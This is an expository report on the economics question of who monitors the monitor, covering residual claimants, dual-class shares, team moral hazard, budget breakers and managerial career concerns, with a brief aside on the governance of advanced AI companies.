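# Ownership of the profit as an answer to who monitors the monitor

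## The question of who monitors the monitor, and the terms it needs

Organisations depend on monitors, which are people or bodies that observe the work of others and can reward, discipline or dismiss them. A foreman monitors a crew, and a board of directors monitors a chief executive. Monitoring is itself work, and it is easy to neglect or exploit because the monitor often sees things that nobody else is in a position to check. The question of who monitors the monitor is about what keeps the monitor diligent and honest. It has a long history in political thought and a shorter one in economics, where a well-known answer is that the monitor should own the firm's profit.

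### The regress

The Roman satirist Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. Some five centuries earlier, a character in Plato's *Republic* had dismissed as absurd the idea that a guardian should need a guard. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) worked out the consequences of Juvenal's suspicion. If nobody can trust the first guardians, they need guardians of their own, who can't be trusted either and so need a third set, and so on. But as Hurwicz noted, "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Letting each guardian watch several people doesn't help much, because the capacity for guarding may still run out.

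So the chain of monitors must end with someone nobody watches, since it can't go on forever in practice, unless it forms a circle. Hurwicz imagined three guards, where guard 1 watches both the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. This works only if each guard monitors effectively, and presumably only if the three don't agree to split the treasure.

Hurwicz was less gloomy than Juvenal and thought that real societies stop the regress in several ways. Some rules need no human guard. A car park, for example, can have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit. Some people, whom Hurwicz called intervenors, behave well without supervision and have the standing to discipline those below them. He thought such people were rare but real. Voters can stand at the top of the chain, since they can throw out officials who tolerate corrupt subordinates.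 Ambition may also stop the regress. In one of Hurwicz's examples, the members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials set up a sting and had them arrested. The sting advanced those officials' careers, so they did not need unusual virtue to act.

Secret tests are another way to motivate a monitor. Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, described a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If Ann pays a bonus for finding a mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. A bonus for finding none fails in the same way, and a flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also none to count. Rahman's solution is for Ann to take money from the till now and then without telling Bob. Bob earns his wage on those nights only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports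 none, so he has to count to know which to report. American airports test their baggage inspectors in much the same way, by superimposing images of bombs on their screens.

The test solves the problem of monitoring Bob, but nobody monitors Ann, who owns the restaurant. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz, the economists from whom Rahman took the title, argued in 1972 that a monitor who keeps the profit, as Ann does, needs no other monitor. The rest of this report is about this way of stopping the regress, so we need to be careful about what "owning the profit" means.

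### The residual claim

Consider a small translation firm with one owner, a few salaried translators and a bank loan. Leave tax aside. Its accounts for a year might look like any of these:

| | Ordinary year | One more dollar comes in | Bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100,000 | $100,001 | $75,000 |
| Wages | $70,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Interest | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Remainder | $20,000 | $20,001 | −$5,000 |

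The translators and the bank have contracts for fixed sums. The owner is promised no fixed sum and takes whatever is left. The right to what is left is called the residual claim, and whoever holds it is the residual claimant. As the second column shows, when one more dollar comes in, the owner gets all of it and the translators and the bank get none. A dollar saved has the same effect as a dollar earned. If the owner discovers that the firm is paying for a day's work that nobody did, and stops paying, the owner keeps the whole saving.

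Fama and Jensen's *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983) gave the standard definition of residual claimants. Most people who deal with an organisation accept either a fixed payment or one tied to a specific measure of their performance. The residual claimants receive the difference between the organisation's uncertain income and these promised payments, so they bear the remaining risk. In return, the people with promised payments agree, openly or tacitly, that the organisation may use what they contribute in the residual claimants' interests. A translator on a 5% sales commission is not a residual claimant, because the commission would keep rising with sales even if costs rose faster and the profit disappeared.

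In the bad year the firm has promised $5,000 more than it has received. An owner who has not formed a company must pay the difference, from personal assets if necessary. Shareholders with limited liability usually don't have to. In Delaware, the American state where many large firms incorporate, the *General Corporation Law* protects shareholders from personal liability for the corporation's debts unless its charter provides otherwise or their own conduct makes them liable. They can lose what they invested, but the rest of the shortfall falls on the bank, the staff, or other creditors. Shareholders therefore have a claim to all of a gain but do not usually bear all of a loss that exceeds their investment.

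### Votes without profit

The owner of the translation firm also runs it. Control rights are the rights to decide what a firm does, and usually take the form of votes attached to shares or a power to appoint directors. In a one-owner firm, the owner holds both these rights and the residual claim, but different people can hold them. Fama and Jensen divided decision-making into four steps: proposing a decision, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring the results and handing out the rewards. The ordinary shareholders of a large corporation bear the residual risk and need have no other role in the organisation.

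A company can use share classes to separate votes from profit. The Delaware Code allows it to issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers. It also allows preferred shares, whose holders collect a stated dividend before other shareholders receive theirs. A holder entitled only to that dividend is more like the bank than the owner. The arrangement that matters most here, usually called dual-class stock, gives both classes the same claim to profit but different voting power. The company in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Colon v. Bumble, Inc* (2023) gave each share one vote, or ten if it belonged to one of two named principal stockholders.

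Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 10, with ten votes each, and the public holds 90, with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or just under 53%, and can elect the board alone while receiving 10% of the profit. More generally, if a founder holds a fraction *s* of the shares and each carries *k* votes against the public's one, the founder keeps a majority as long as *ks* is greater than 1 − *s*, that is, *s* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share, the founder can sell down to about 9.1% of the company before losing control, and with twenty, to about 4.8%.

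Non-voting shares remove the limit. If the same company issues 900 of them to the public, the founder's 10 shares become 1% of the total but still carry the same majority of the votes. As the Delaware Court of Chancery observed, insiders who can issue such stock can keep control whatever their economic stake.

A founder who controls a company with 10% of its equity gains ten cents from an extra dollar of profit. When the founder spends a dollar of the company's money on something only the founder enjoys, the other shareholders bear ninety cents of the cost. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) argues that such a person escapes two kinds of discipline. Where shareholdings are scattered, managers who do badly may lose their jobs in a takeover. A majority owner doesn't face that threat but bears most of the cost of a bad decision. A controller with a small stake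 is safe from a takeover and bears little of the cost. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined the governance documents of American dual-class companies and found that over 80% of the controllers could be sure of keeping control with less than a tenth of the equity.

Control can come from contracts as well as votes. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) points out that Delaware law now lets a board give core powers by contract to a shareholder, even one with a small economic stake. Under a definition the state adopted in 2025, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling stockholder only if it has the right to appoint most of the board, so a founder may have a great deal of influence without legally having control.

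Two other legal forms used by AI companies change what the people in charge may do with the profit or with their power. One is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that names a public purpose in its charter. The Delaware Code requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests with that purpose and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Only shareholders who own enough of the shares, generally at least 2%, can sue to enforce this duty.

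A nonprofit works under a nondistribution constraint, the rule that it may not pay its surplus to the people who control it. It can still make money and pay its directors reasonable salaries. If a nonprofit holds the controlling votes in a company, the people who cast those votes have control rights but no residual claim.

### Slackness and abuse

A monitor can fail through slackness, which means doing too little. Rahman's example is an airport inspector who daydreams behind the X-ray machine while the suitcases go by. Nobody else can tell whether the inspector is paying attention. A monitor can also fail through abuse, which means using the position against the people it affects. Hurwicz cited newspaper reports of guardians whom American courts had appointed to look after people's property, and who dishonestly squandered it. The courts had trouble monitoring the guardians.

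In the restaurant, Bob is slack if he doesn't count the till. He is abusive if he counts it carefully, pockets the difference and reports that all is well. You can easily tell the two faults apart by imagining that the monitor tries harder. More effort would make the daydreaming inspector a good one, but the dishonest guardian would steal more.

Economists usually use the word "shirking" for both neglecting work and misusing company money. The Fraser Institute's *Firms Exist to Solve Problems*, a primer on Alchian, Demsetz and their colleagues, notes that the word can mean failing to perform expected tasks but more often refers to managers spending company money on things like fancy meals and first-class travel. A manager who commits the minor abuse of flying first class at the shareholders' expense may still work very long hours, so a theory that explains how to prevent shirking may explain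 how to prevent only one of these faults, or both.

The ambiguity does little harm in a restaurant, but it matters far more when the monitor is the head of a company with a decisive technology, one that would let whoever commands it overpower rivals and perhaps governments. Advanced AI might be such a technology. The head of the company could be slack by skimming the safety tests, approving the release, and leaving a dangerous system running. But the head could also have the system built to serve private ends and use it against competitors, employees or the state. Laziness is not the problem in that case, so owning the profit offers no protection if it only gives a monitor a reason to work harder. It would also have to make the head expect to lose more than they gain from the attempt.

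The people at risk are also different. Fama and Jensen confined their analysis to private organisations that depend on voluntary contracting and exchange. The translators and the bank could have refused the wages and interest they agreed to. Citizens whose government lost a contest with a company would have made no such agreement. Most of them would have no share of the remainder, and they could not protect themselves by going to work for someone else, as a translator can.

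## The argument that the owner of the profit needs no monitor

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, Alchian and Demsetz (1972) try to explain why firms exist. They ask, for example, why a cabinetmaker might work for a lumber mill in some cases and run a separate business that buys wood from the mill in others. Their explanation starts from a problem of measurement, and their answer to who monitors the monitor is one step in that explanation.

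### Why teams slacken

An organisation works better if people's rewards follow what they produce. Markets often achieve this without anyone trying. A farmer who grows 10% more wheat and sells it at the going price takes in 10% more money. But suppose two men lift cargo into trucks together. You can weigh what they have loaded, but you can't tell from the total how much each man contributed.

Alchian and Demsetz called this team production. It uses several types of resources, and its product is not the sum of separate outputs from each. If *Z* is the output and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the two men's efforts, the condition is ∂²*Z*/∂*X*₁∂*X*₂ ≠ 0, which means that the extra output from a little more effort by one man depends on how hard the other is working. For example, if *Z* = *X*₁ × *X*₂ and the efforts are 4 and 5, output is 20. Without either man it would be zero, so each could claim credit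 for all 20, and there is no way to divide the credit from the total alone.

Watching the men gives some clues, such as how quickly each moves to the next piece, how many cigarette breaks he takes, and whether the load tilts towards his side. If watching took no time or trouble, neither man would slack, because he would bear the whole loss himself. In practice it takes both, so each can rest and leave the other to bear part of the loss. Alchian and Demsetz pointed out that professors similarly use office telephones and stationery for private purposes, and that universities tolerate this because finding the culprits would cost more than it saved. Salaries are lower as a result, and the professors would prefer perfect detection and higher pay if detection were free.

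The problem gets worse as the team grows. Suppose ten people share their output equally, and an extra effort that costs any one of them 30 adds 100 to the total, whatever the others do. The person who makes the effort gets back 10 of the 100 and ends up 20 worse off. If all ten made it, output would rise by 1,000 and each would be 70 better off, but each would do better still by leaving the extra effort to the other nine. The effort would be worth making in a team of three, where a member would get back a little over 33, but not in a team of four, where a member would get back only 25.

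Alchian and Demsetz argued that competition from outsiders would only partly deal with slackers, for two reasons. An outsider could offer to take a slack member's place for a smaller share, but would have to know which teams contain slackers, and this is hard to learn from a team's output. The newcomer would also bear only a fraction of the loss from resting. With a smaller share, the newcomer has, if anything, more reason to rest than the person who left.

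### Paying the monitor with what is left

Another remedy is for someone to specialise in monitoring. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, the monitor catches people shirking, but also measures output, divides up the rewards and tells people what to do and how to do it. They compared the job to that of a football coach, who chooses the tactics and sends in the plays.

But the monitor's work is as hard to measure as anyone else's, because the weight of the cargo doesn't show how closely the monitor was watching. Rivals for the job put some pressure on the monitor, but they face the same difficulties as the outsider who wants to join the team. So Alchian and Demsetz proposed that the other members agree to take fixed amounts and the monitor take whatever remains.

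Suppose an extra hour of monitoring costs the monitor 40 in effort and adds 100 to output. Whether the monitor puts in the hour depends on how much of the 100 comes back:

| How the monitor is paid | Received from the extra hour | Cost of the hour | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| 20% of the residual | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| The whole residual | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The hour produces a net gain of 60 for the team, including the monitor. A monitor who received a salary or 20% of the residual would still skip it, because the monitor gains from the hour only with a share above 40%.

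Alchian and Demsetz made the argument in words, but it is easy to put in symbols. Let *m* be the amount of monitoring, *Y*(*m*) the team's output, *c*(*m*) the cost of monitoring to the monitor, *F* the fixed payments to everyone else, and *s* the monitor's share of the residual. The monitor's gain, apart from any salary, is *s*[*Y*(*m*) − *F*] − *c*(*m*). With diminishing returns, this is greatest where

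*s*·*Y*′(*m*) = *c*′(*m*).

The fixed payments drop out because they don't change with *m*. The team as a whole does best where *Y*′(*m*) = *c*′(*m*), and the two conditions are the same only if *s* = 1. With any smaller share, the monitor stops too early. Suppose successive hours of monitoring add 100, 75, 50 and 25 to output, and each costs the monitor 40. A monitor with the whole residual works three hours. A monitor with half of it works only one, because the second hour would bring the monitor only 37.50. The two missing hours would have added 45 to output, net of their cost.

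The regress stops with the owner of the residual because nobody needs to know how many hours the owner works. An owner who takes the afternoon off loses income. Alchian and Demsetz's own claim was a little more cautious than the claim that the owner needs no monitor. They wrote that the residual gives the monitor "an added incentive not to shirk" and that it would reduce shirking.

The arrangement also gives each of the ten members more reason to rest. Each used to get back 10 of every 100 they added, but on a fixed wage they get back nothing. Alchian and Demsetz assumed that an alert monitor would more than make up for this. For that to happen, the monitor must be able to judge people's work by watching them, at a reasonable cost.

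### The rights of an owner

A claim to the profit gives a monitor little power on its own. Alchian and Demsetz therefore gave the monitor four further rights: to observe the others at work, to be the only party who has a contract with each of them, to change who is on the team, and to sell the whole position. They defined ownership of the "classical firm", where the owner is also the boss, as these five rights together.

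The right to observe allows the monitor to earn the residual by monitoring. Someone with a claim to the profit who never saw the work would want the team to do well but would not know whom to reward.

The right to be the common party to all the contracts makes it easier for the monitor to act on what they see. If ten people all had agreements with one another, there would be 45 agreements, and a change in one person's pay might reopen many of them. With a central party there are only ten, and the monitor can revise one without changing the other nine.

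The right to change the team's membership gives the monitor a way to punish shirking. The Fraser Institute primer describes a case where the monitor lacked that right. One of its authors, a business professor, used to set research papers for small groups of students and give everyone in a group the same grade. Most groups appointed a leader, whose job included dealing with slackers. But the leader couldn't throw anyone out, and got no reward for confronting classmates who would be around for the rest of the course. The limited discipline came mostly from gossip, as students compared notes and kept known slackers out of their later groups. In the classical firm any member can quit, but only the monitor can remove somebody else without breaking up the team.

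The right to sell gives the monitor a reason to care about what happens after leaving. Suppose that training the team properly would cost 300 now and add 100 to profit in each of the next ten years. A monitor who plans to retire in two years and can't sell the position would collect only 200, and so wouldn't pay for the training. If the monitor can sell to someone who understands what the training has done, the remaining eight years of gains could raise the sale price by up to 800, ignoring interest, which makes the training well worth its cost. The Fraser Institute likewise points out that an owner who builds a team of people who don't shirk can collect the future benefit by selling the business.

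These rights also give the owner a reason to pay people according to their contributions. If the owner rewarded favourites instead, hard workers would feel cheated, slackers would feel safe, and profit would fall. So the owner's interest in profit gives the members some protection, as long as treating them unfairly reduces profit.

### Who should hold the claim

In *The Entrepreneur's Reward for Self-Policing*, Barzel (1987) argued more generally that the residual should go to the team member whose contribution is hardest to measure, whether or not that person is the monitor. For example, one person might make a specialty product while a dealer buys the materials, arranges credit and sells the result. The maker's work is fairly routine, and a small sample of it reveals a lot. The dealer's work depends on finding bargains and striking deals, so after a bad year it is hard to tell whether the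 dealer was unlucky or lazy. If the dealer employs the maker by the hour and keeps what is left, nobody else needs to find out which it was, because the dealer bears the losses from both.

Barzel's employer does some of the productive work and spends only part of the day supervising. In a model with two such people, the one whose market wage rises relative to the other's eventually becomes the employer. Employees inevitably slack to some degree, and the loss is greater when the employee's time is more valuable, so at some point it becomes more profitable to make that person the employer. Barzel suggested testing this on ditch-digging, where one person operates a bulldozer and another drives a truck. When truck drivers' wages rise relative to bulldozer operators', more of the drivers should be employers.

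Alchian later changed his view. Alchian and Woodward (1988), in *The Firm Is Dead; Long Live the Firm*, argued that the residual belongs with the people whose resources would lose the most value if the team broke up, because they will pay the most for control. In their account, whoever is best at directing the work leads the team and need not own any of the firm. The residual claim therefore protects an investment, and the owners may still have to monitor the manager.

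Monitoring is harder in some businesses than in others. Alchian and Woodward called a resource "plastic" if its user has a wide range of legitimate choices about what to do with it. The managers of a steel plant have little choice about how to run it, whereas those of a drug laboratory can choose a dull project with a modest but sure payoff or a long shot. Distant owners can therefore trust the steel managers more easily. Alchian and Woodward listed software firms, law firms and fashion designers among the especially plastic enterprises. They expected the costs of monitoring to explain why managers hold large stakes in some firms and none in others.

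### Partnerships, corporations and nonprofits

Most organisations don't have a single owner who holds all five rights. Alchian and Demsetz tried to explain the exceptions with the same reasoning.

They thought that sharing the profit among everyone could work in small teams, where each person's share is large enough to matter and colleagues can watch one another. It also suits work that is hard to judge from outside. A foreman can direct dock workers without loading any cargo, but someone directing a lawyer's preparation of a case in detail would have to do much of it themselves. So lawyers tend to form partnerships, in which the people who share the profit also know enough to recognise poor work.

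In the large corporation, thousands of shareholders hold the residual claim. A shareholder who studied every decision would do all the work and receive a tiny part of the benefit, so shareholders leave the decisions to managers and keep the right to replace them. This seems to bring back the original problem, since the managers who monitor the staff own little of the profit. Alchian and Demsetz answered that rivals inside and outside the company want the managers' jobs, and that shareholders can sell their shares freely. If managers slacken, an outsider can buy enough votes to remove them and profit from the improvement. They even suggested thinking of shareholders as investors, rather like unusually optimistic bondholders, and not as joint owners who run the business.

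It would not pay a corporation to eliminate shirking entirely, because monitoring also costs money. According to the Fraser Institute, Demsetz later argued that competition pushes companies towards the arrangement with the lowest combined cost of monitoring and remaining shirking. Stock should end up with fewer and larger shareholders where managers have many opportunities to waste money, and ownership can be more scattered where they have few.

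Alchian and Demsetz saw the absence of an owner chiefly as a weakness, and they predicted more slackness in nonprofits and mutually owned firms, such as colleges, churches, country clubs and mutual insurers. Nobody can buy the claim to such an organisation's future surplus, improve its management and keep the increased value. They added, perhaps not entirely seriously, that the nonprofit form would suit activities where people want more shirking, and where they don't want market values to redirect what the organisation does. The second is a good reason to choose a nonprofit.

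### Firing the grocer

Alchian and Demsetz also denied that an employer has any special power over employees. They called the common belief that a firm can settle matters by command in a way that a market can't a delusion. An employer can stop dealing with an employee or sue, but a customer can do the same to a shop. "I can fire my grocer by stopping purchases from him," they wrote. Telling an employee to type one letter instead of filing another document is like telling the grocer to sell you tuna instead of bread. The employer is always renegotiating, on terms that both sides must accept.

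If this is right, it hardly matters who hires whom. *Alchian and Demsetz (1972), Dallas Cowboys Edition*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, concludes that workers may just as easily hire bosses, and can fire them by quitting.

Many economists have disagreed. In *Coase and Simon Got It Right, Alchian and Demsetz Got It Wrong*, Klein (2006) sided with the older view of Ronald Coase and Herbert Simon that authority inside firms is real. According to *Armen Alchian dies at age 98* (2013), John Roberts objected that when a customer "fires" a butcher, the butcher keeps the shop, the tools and all the other customers. An employee who leaves a firm usually loses the use of its machines, patents and name, and probably much of their access to its people. The same obituary reports that Alchian himself called the claim incorrect in 1984, and that Demsetz dismissed it in 1995 as "a mere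 aside".

Owning the profit gives an owner a reason to work hard, but no reason to treat other people well except where treating them badly reduces profit. The ability to leave protects employees. If leaving would hurt an employee a great deal and the owner only a little, the owner has power over that employee, and owning the profit does nothing to restrain that power.

Alchian and Demsetz's discussion of trade unions in the original paper implies that the owner of the profit needs a monitor for some purposes. Employees can easily check that their wages have arrived, but it is harder to check whether the employer is looking after their pensions or accident insurance, and an employer can gain by skimping on these. Alchian and Demsetz thought that employees would therefore want to hire a specialist to monitor the employer, and that a union does this job. They noted that the union's officials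 might also misuse the pension fund, so the union needs a monitor too.

### The boat-pullers

The economist Steven Cheung gave the best-known illustration of the argument in 1983. Cheung wrote that before the communist regime, large groups of Chinese workers walked along the shore towing wooden boats, and they agreed to hire a monitor to whip them. In the passage, reprinted in *Incentives matter* (2008), Cheung explained that even if every puller was honest, it would be too costly to measure how much each had contributed to moving the boat.

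The evidence for the story is very thin. The statistician Andrew Gelman traced it in a blog post, *Did Chinese laborers on the Yangtze pay someone to whip them?* (2022). As a seven-year-old refugee during the war, Cheung travelled by river through Guangxi and saw men dragging the boat and an overseer with a whip. Cheung's mother said that the boatmen had hired the overseer, but in 2018 Cheung admitted that she might have made this up to entertain him. Other economists added details to the story. A 2015 article in the *Journal of Political Economy* attributed to Cheung a passage, in quotation marks, about oarsmen on the Yangtze and a titled English woman who complains of cruelty, but the page it cited mentions none of these.

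Even if the story is true, it illustrates only half of the argument, that workers may want somebody to discipline them. The pullers pay the man with the whip, but nothing in the story suggests that he keeps the profit of the voyage, so he could slacken like any other hired monitor.

### What the conclusion assumes

The conclusion that an owner needs no monitor depends on several assumptions. Alchian and Demsetz stated some of them and left others implicit.

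**The argument holds only if the profit includes every cost of the monitor's acts.** Suppose an act adds *p* to profit and costs people outside the firm *e*, which the firm never has to pay. The owner considers *p*, but the total effect is *p* − *e*. So *e* must be zero for everything the monitor might do, either because the act harms no outsider or because contracts and courts make the firm pay for the harm. If a factory owner who keeps the whole profit can save 100 by dumping waste that costs the neighbours 300, and nobody makes the firm pay for the damage, the owner has a reason to dump it.

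**The monitor can bear losses.** The owner must have enough wealth at stake to cover the largest loss that any available decision could cause. A venture with an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 200 loses 50 on average. But an owner who can lose no more than 50 gains 25 on average, so the owner goes ahead and lets the creditors and employees absorb the rest of any loss. Barzel saw the owner's capital as a partial solution because it serves as a bond, which loses value if the owner fails to pay the others what they were promised. Alchian and Woodward noted that lenders' contracts include restrictions to stop shareholders from gambling in this way, but that the restrictions are imperfect.

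**Team members can leave.** Each member must have an alternative about as good as staying, and be able to take it at almost no cost. Then the owner can't impose terms worse than those on offer elsewhere. The critical essay *A Tale of Two Cities* argues that Alchian and Demsetz assumed this without defending it, by setting the cost of switching near zero for both employer and employee, and that their core argument starts to fail without it. Alchian later gave good reasons to doubt the assumption. He and Woodward observed that people who work together learn about one another's talents, and that this knowledge is worth little anywhere else. Workers may also buy houses whose value depends on the firm, or accept low pay now in return for a pension. An employer can then threaten to take away some of what they have invested, which economists call holdup.

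**Rivals can bid for the role.** Someone who would run the team better must be able to discover this, raise the money and buy the position. The residual claim rewards effort, but it can't make an incompetent monitor competent. If the present owner can make 100 a year from the team and a rival could make 150, both would gain from a sale at some price. Competition also matters when the members first choose a monitor and settle how much to keep for themselves. If only one person can do the job, that person can demand nearly everything the team gains from having a monitor.

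The argument depends on the assumption that the monitor can fail only through slackness, by choosing too low a value of *m*, so that more effort from the monitor is always better for the people affected. Alchian and Demsetz defined slackness broadly. They used "leisure" for every benefit other than money, including the professor's private telephone calls as well as the dock worker's rest. Owning the whole residual discourages both, because an owner who makes private calls on the firm's telephone pays the bill. But it encourages misuses of the position that increase profit. If the person running a firm can take 1,000 from the pension fund unnoticed and add it to the firm's income, a salaried manager gains nothing, a manager with a fifth of the residual gains 200, and an owner with all of it gains 1,000.

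## Economists who say discipline can come without ownership

An owner who keeps the profit has a reason to work hard, but may also have a reason to take money from the pension fund. Some economists think a firm can keep people diligent without making the monitor its owner. In one account, a target for the whole team makes monitoring unnecessary. In another, managers work hard because their future salaries depend on it. In a third, the monitor does the job because someone keeps testing the monitor in secret.

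### A bonus for everyone or no one

In the earlier example, ten people share their output equally, and each can make an extra effort that costs 30 and adds 100. Nobody makes it, because each would get back only 10. Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no way of dividing the output can fully solve this problem if the members share out exactly what they produce and nobody can see who did what.

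To see why, suppose all ten are making the effort and one of them stops. Output falls by 100. Nobody knows who stopped, so the only way to deter everyone is to cut everyone's pay by at least 30, or 300 in total. That is 200 more than the lost output, and the members have to divide the 200 among themselves, so some of them lose less than 30 and would do better to rest.

A team of three could manage, since three cuts of 30 come to only 90. But people can usually choose how hard to work, not just whether to work, and then even a team of two fails. Let *a*ᵢ be member *i*'s effort, *v*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) its cost to that member, *x* the team's output and *s*ᵢ(*x*) the member's pay. The team does best if each member stops where a little more effort would cost exactly what it adds to output:

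∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

But each member actually stops where a little more effort would cost what it adds to that member's pay:

*s*ᵢ′(*x*) · ∂*x*/∂*a*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ′(*a*ᵢ).

The two conditions agree only if *s*ᵢ′(*x*) = 1, meaning the member receives all of the last dollar. In a team of *n* people, these marginal shares must therefore add up to *n*. But if the members' pay always adds up to output, their marginal shares must add up to 1, so a team of two or more can't meet both requirements. Border (2004) noted in *Moral hazard in teams* that this calculation covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. Border's full proof also covers rules with sudden jumps, and it uses the same reasoning as the example of the 300 and the 100.

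The shares can get very small in practice. In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont linked pay in its fibres division to the division's profit. 鵜野 (2024), in *階層組織の失敗*, a Japanese review of the debate over Holmstrom's idea, gives the example of a marketing specialist there who wanted to trim the advertising budget. If the specialist saved $10,000, and half of it went into a bonus pool for 20,000 employees, the specialist would receive 25 cents. Yet people sometimes respond to incentives more strongly than the theory predicts. The specialist told the *Wall Street Journal* about checking expenses three or four times, up from twice at most before the plan.

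Holmstrom's solution was to let money leave the team. Suppose each member receives 100 if the team produces the full 1,000 of extra output. If it falls short at all, the members get nothing and an outsider takes whatever extra output there is. A member who works now gains 70 after the cost of the effort, as long as the others work too, and a member who rests gains nothing. So all ten work, and nobody has to watch them. Economists call the outsider a budget breaker, because the members' pay no longer has to add up to output.

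The team could instead threaten to throw the output away, but nobody would believe the threat. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, pointed out that once output had turned out low, all the members would want to tear up the contract and share what they had produced. An outsider entitled to the money would refuse to let them.

This gives the owner of the residual a different job from the one Alchian and Demsetz described. Holmstrom wrote that "the principal's role is not essentially one of monitoring". The owner only has to stay out of the work and collect when the team fails. Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), in *The Theory of the Firm*, observed that the people who monitor in firms rarely hold the residual claim, and that partnerships and cooperatives have supervisors too. They suggested that the distinctive feature of a corporation might be that its owners stay out of its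 decisions. On this view, shareholders' distance from the business may be useful.

### The outsider who gains from failure

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, suggested that the outsider is the weakness in group bonuses, which would explain why firms still spend so much on supervisors. In the example, the outsider gets nothing if all ten people work and 900 if one of them rests, so the outsider can gain by secretly paying one member 80 to rest. The member accepts, because working would bring only 70. The outsider keeps 820, and the other nine receive nothing for work that cost each of them 30.

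A gentler rule doesn't remove the temptation. Any rule that makes all ten people work must cut their pay by at least 300 when output falls by 100. If the outsider receives the difference, each lapse is worth at least 200 to the outsider, who can always afford to pay for one. The team needs an outsider who won't forgive a shortfall, but an outsider who gains that much from a shortfall has a reason to cause one. 鵜野 adds that a second outsider, brought in to control the first, would recreate the problem in a group of twelve.

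Du Pont's employees had a similar worry, though not about bribes. A union representative at one of its nylon factories asked how they would know whether they had reached the profit target. Management calculated the profit, and some employees feared that it would write down the value of assets to miss the target.

Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replied that the outsider can be paid in a way that removes any reason to cheat. In one version, the members see the output and dismiss the outsider if it is too low. In the simple model this never punishes an honest outsider, because output falls short only if someone has cheated. In a real firm, output may also fall short because a customer went bankrupt. The threat of dismissal also works only if the outsider wants to keep the job. The outsider in the example earns nothing in a good year, so the members would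 have to pay a generous salary to somebody who does no work. They would also be monitoring the person who disciplines them, much like Hurwicz's circle of three guards.

Rasmusen found a way to do without the outsider if the members dislike risk. When output falls short, the team draws lots, and one member takes everything while the other nine get nothing. A member who rests then has a one-in-ten chance of 900, worth 90 on average, while working brings 70 for sure. A gambler would still rest, but a sufficiently cautious person would work. Rasmusen called this the "massacre" contract and proved that, for a team of similar people, it works whenever any contract that keeps all the money in the team does. The team has to hold the draw before its members can agree to cancel it. Few people seem likely to sign such a contract, but it gives no outsider a reason to want the team to fail.

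### Careers, boards and takeovers

Holmstrom's scheme depends on a target that everyone can verify. Such a target is harder to set for the head of a large company, whose decisions may take years to pay off. In *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm*, Fama (1980) argued that such managers have another reason to work because their next salary depends on their record.

Fama called ownership of the firm "an irrelevant concept" because, in his view, shareholders own capital, managers own their skills, and the firm is just the set of contracts that brings them together. Sensible shareholders spread their money across many companies so they don't depend on any one, which gives them little reason to watch any of them closely. Managers usually can't spread their careers in the same way, and their reputations suffer if the company does badly, so they may care more about its success than its supposed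 owners do.

Suppose a manager's slacking costs the company 100 this year. Employers can't tell whether the poor result came from laziness or bad luck, so they reduce the manager's salary next year by only 20. But the bad year stays on the manager's record, and lowers the following year's salary by 16, the next by 12.80, and so on. These reductions eventually add up to 100. In Fama's model they are the fractions

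1 − φ, φ(1 − φ), φ²(1 − φ), …

of the original loss, where φ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when luck has more influence on results. In the example φ is 0.8. The fractions always add up to 1, so if we ignore interest, the manager eventually pays for the whole loss, just as an owner would. Moving to another company doesn't help, because the new employer looks at the same record. Fama called this process "ex post settling up".

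This discipline works fully only if the manager has a long career ahead. Over *k* years the manager pays a fraction 1 − φᵏ of the loss. If φ is 0.8, this is nearly 99% for somebody with twenty years left and about 49% for somebody with three. Fama acknowledged this problem, and also that the threat of lower salaries might not outweigh the gains from "outright theft". A manager who can steal enough may never need another job. The theory also requires employers to judge past performance sensibly, though Fama thought they could learn a lot from share prices.

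Somebody must also be able to remove a bad manager. Fama expected junior managers to put some pressure on their superiors, since they want to be promoted past lazy ones and don't want a failing company on their records. The board of directors can remove managers at the top. But Fama saw that senior managers who controlled the board might stop competing with one another and collude to take the shareholders' money. Outside directors would make this less likely by acting as referees.

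Fama and Jensen turned this into a general theory of how to divide power. They distinguished "decision management", which means proposing a decision and carrying it out, from "decision control", which means approving it and then measuring and rewarding performance. For example, a manager might propose and build a new factory, but the board would decide whether to approve it and later judge whether it had been worth the money. Auditors apply the same principle when they recommend that the person who sends bills should not also record customers' payments.

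Fama and Jensen argued that organisations need to separate decision management from decision control when the people making decisions don't bear most of the financial consequences. If the same few people do both, those people should hold the residual claim. So they accepted something like Alchian and Demsetz's answer for a small business where one person knows everything important. In a large company, relevant knowledge is scattered among many people, and requiring the managers to be the owners would mean choosing them for their wealth and willingness to take risks as well as their ability. With so much of their money in one company, they might also turn down risky projects worth pursuing.

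That leaves the question of who monitors the board. Fama and Jensen answered that most outside directors hold important jobs in other organisations and want a reputation for supervising managers well. That reputation suffers if the board fails badly enough for an outsider to take over the company. They called the market for takeovers an "external court of last resort". Suppose a badly run company's shares sell for $60 but would be worth $100 under better management. A bidder could buy a majority at $80 each, replace the board, and make $20 on each share it bought.

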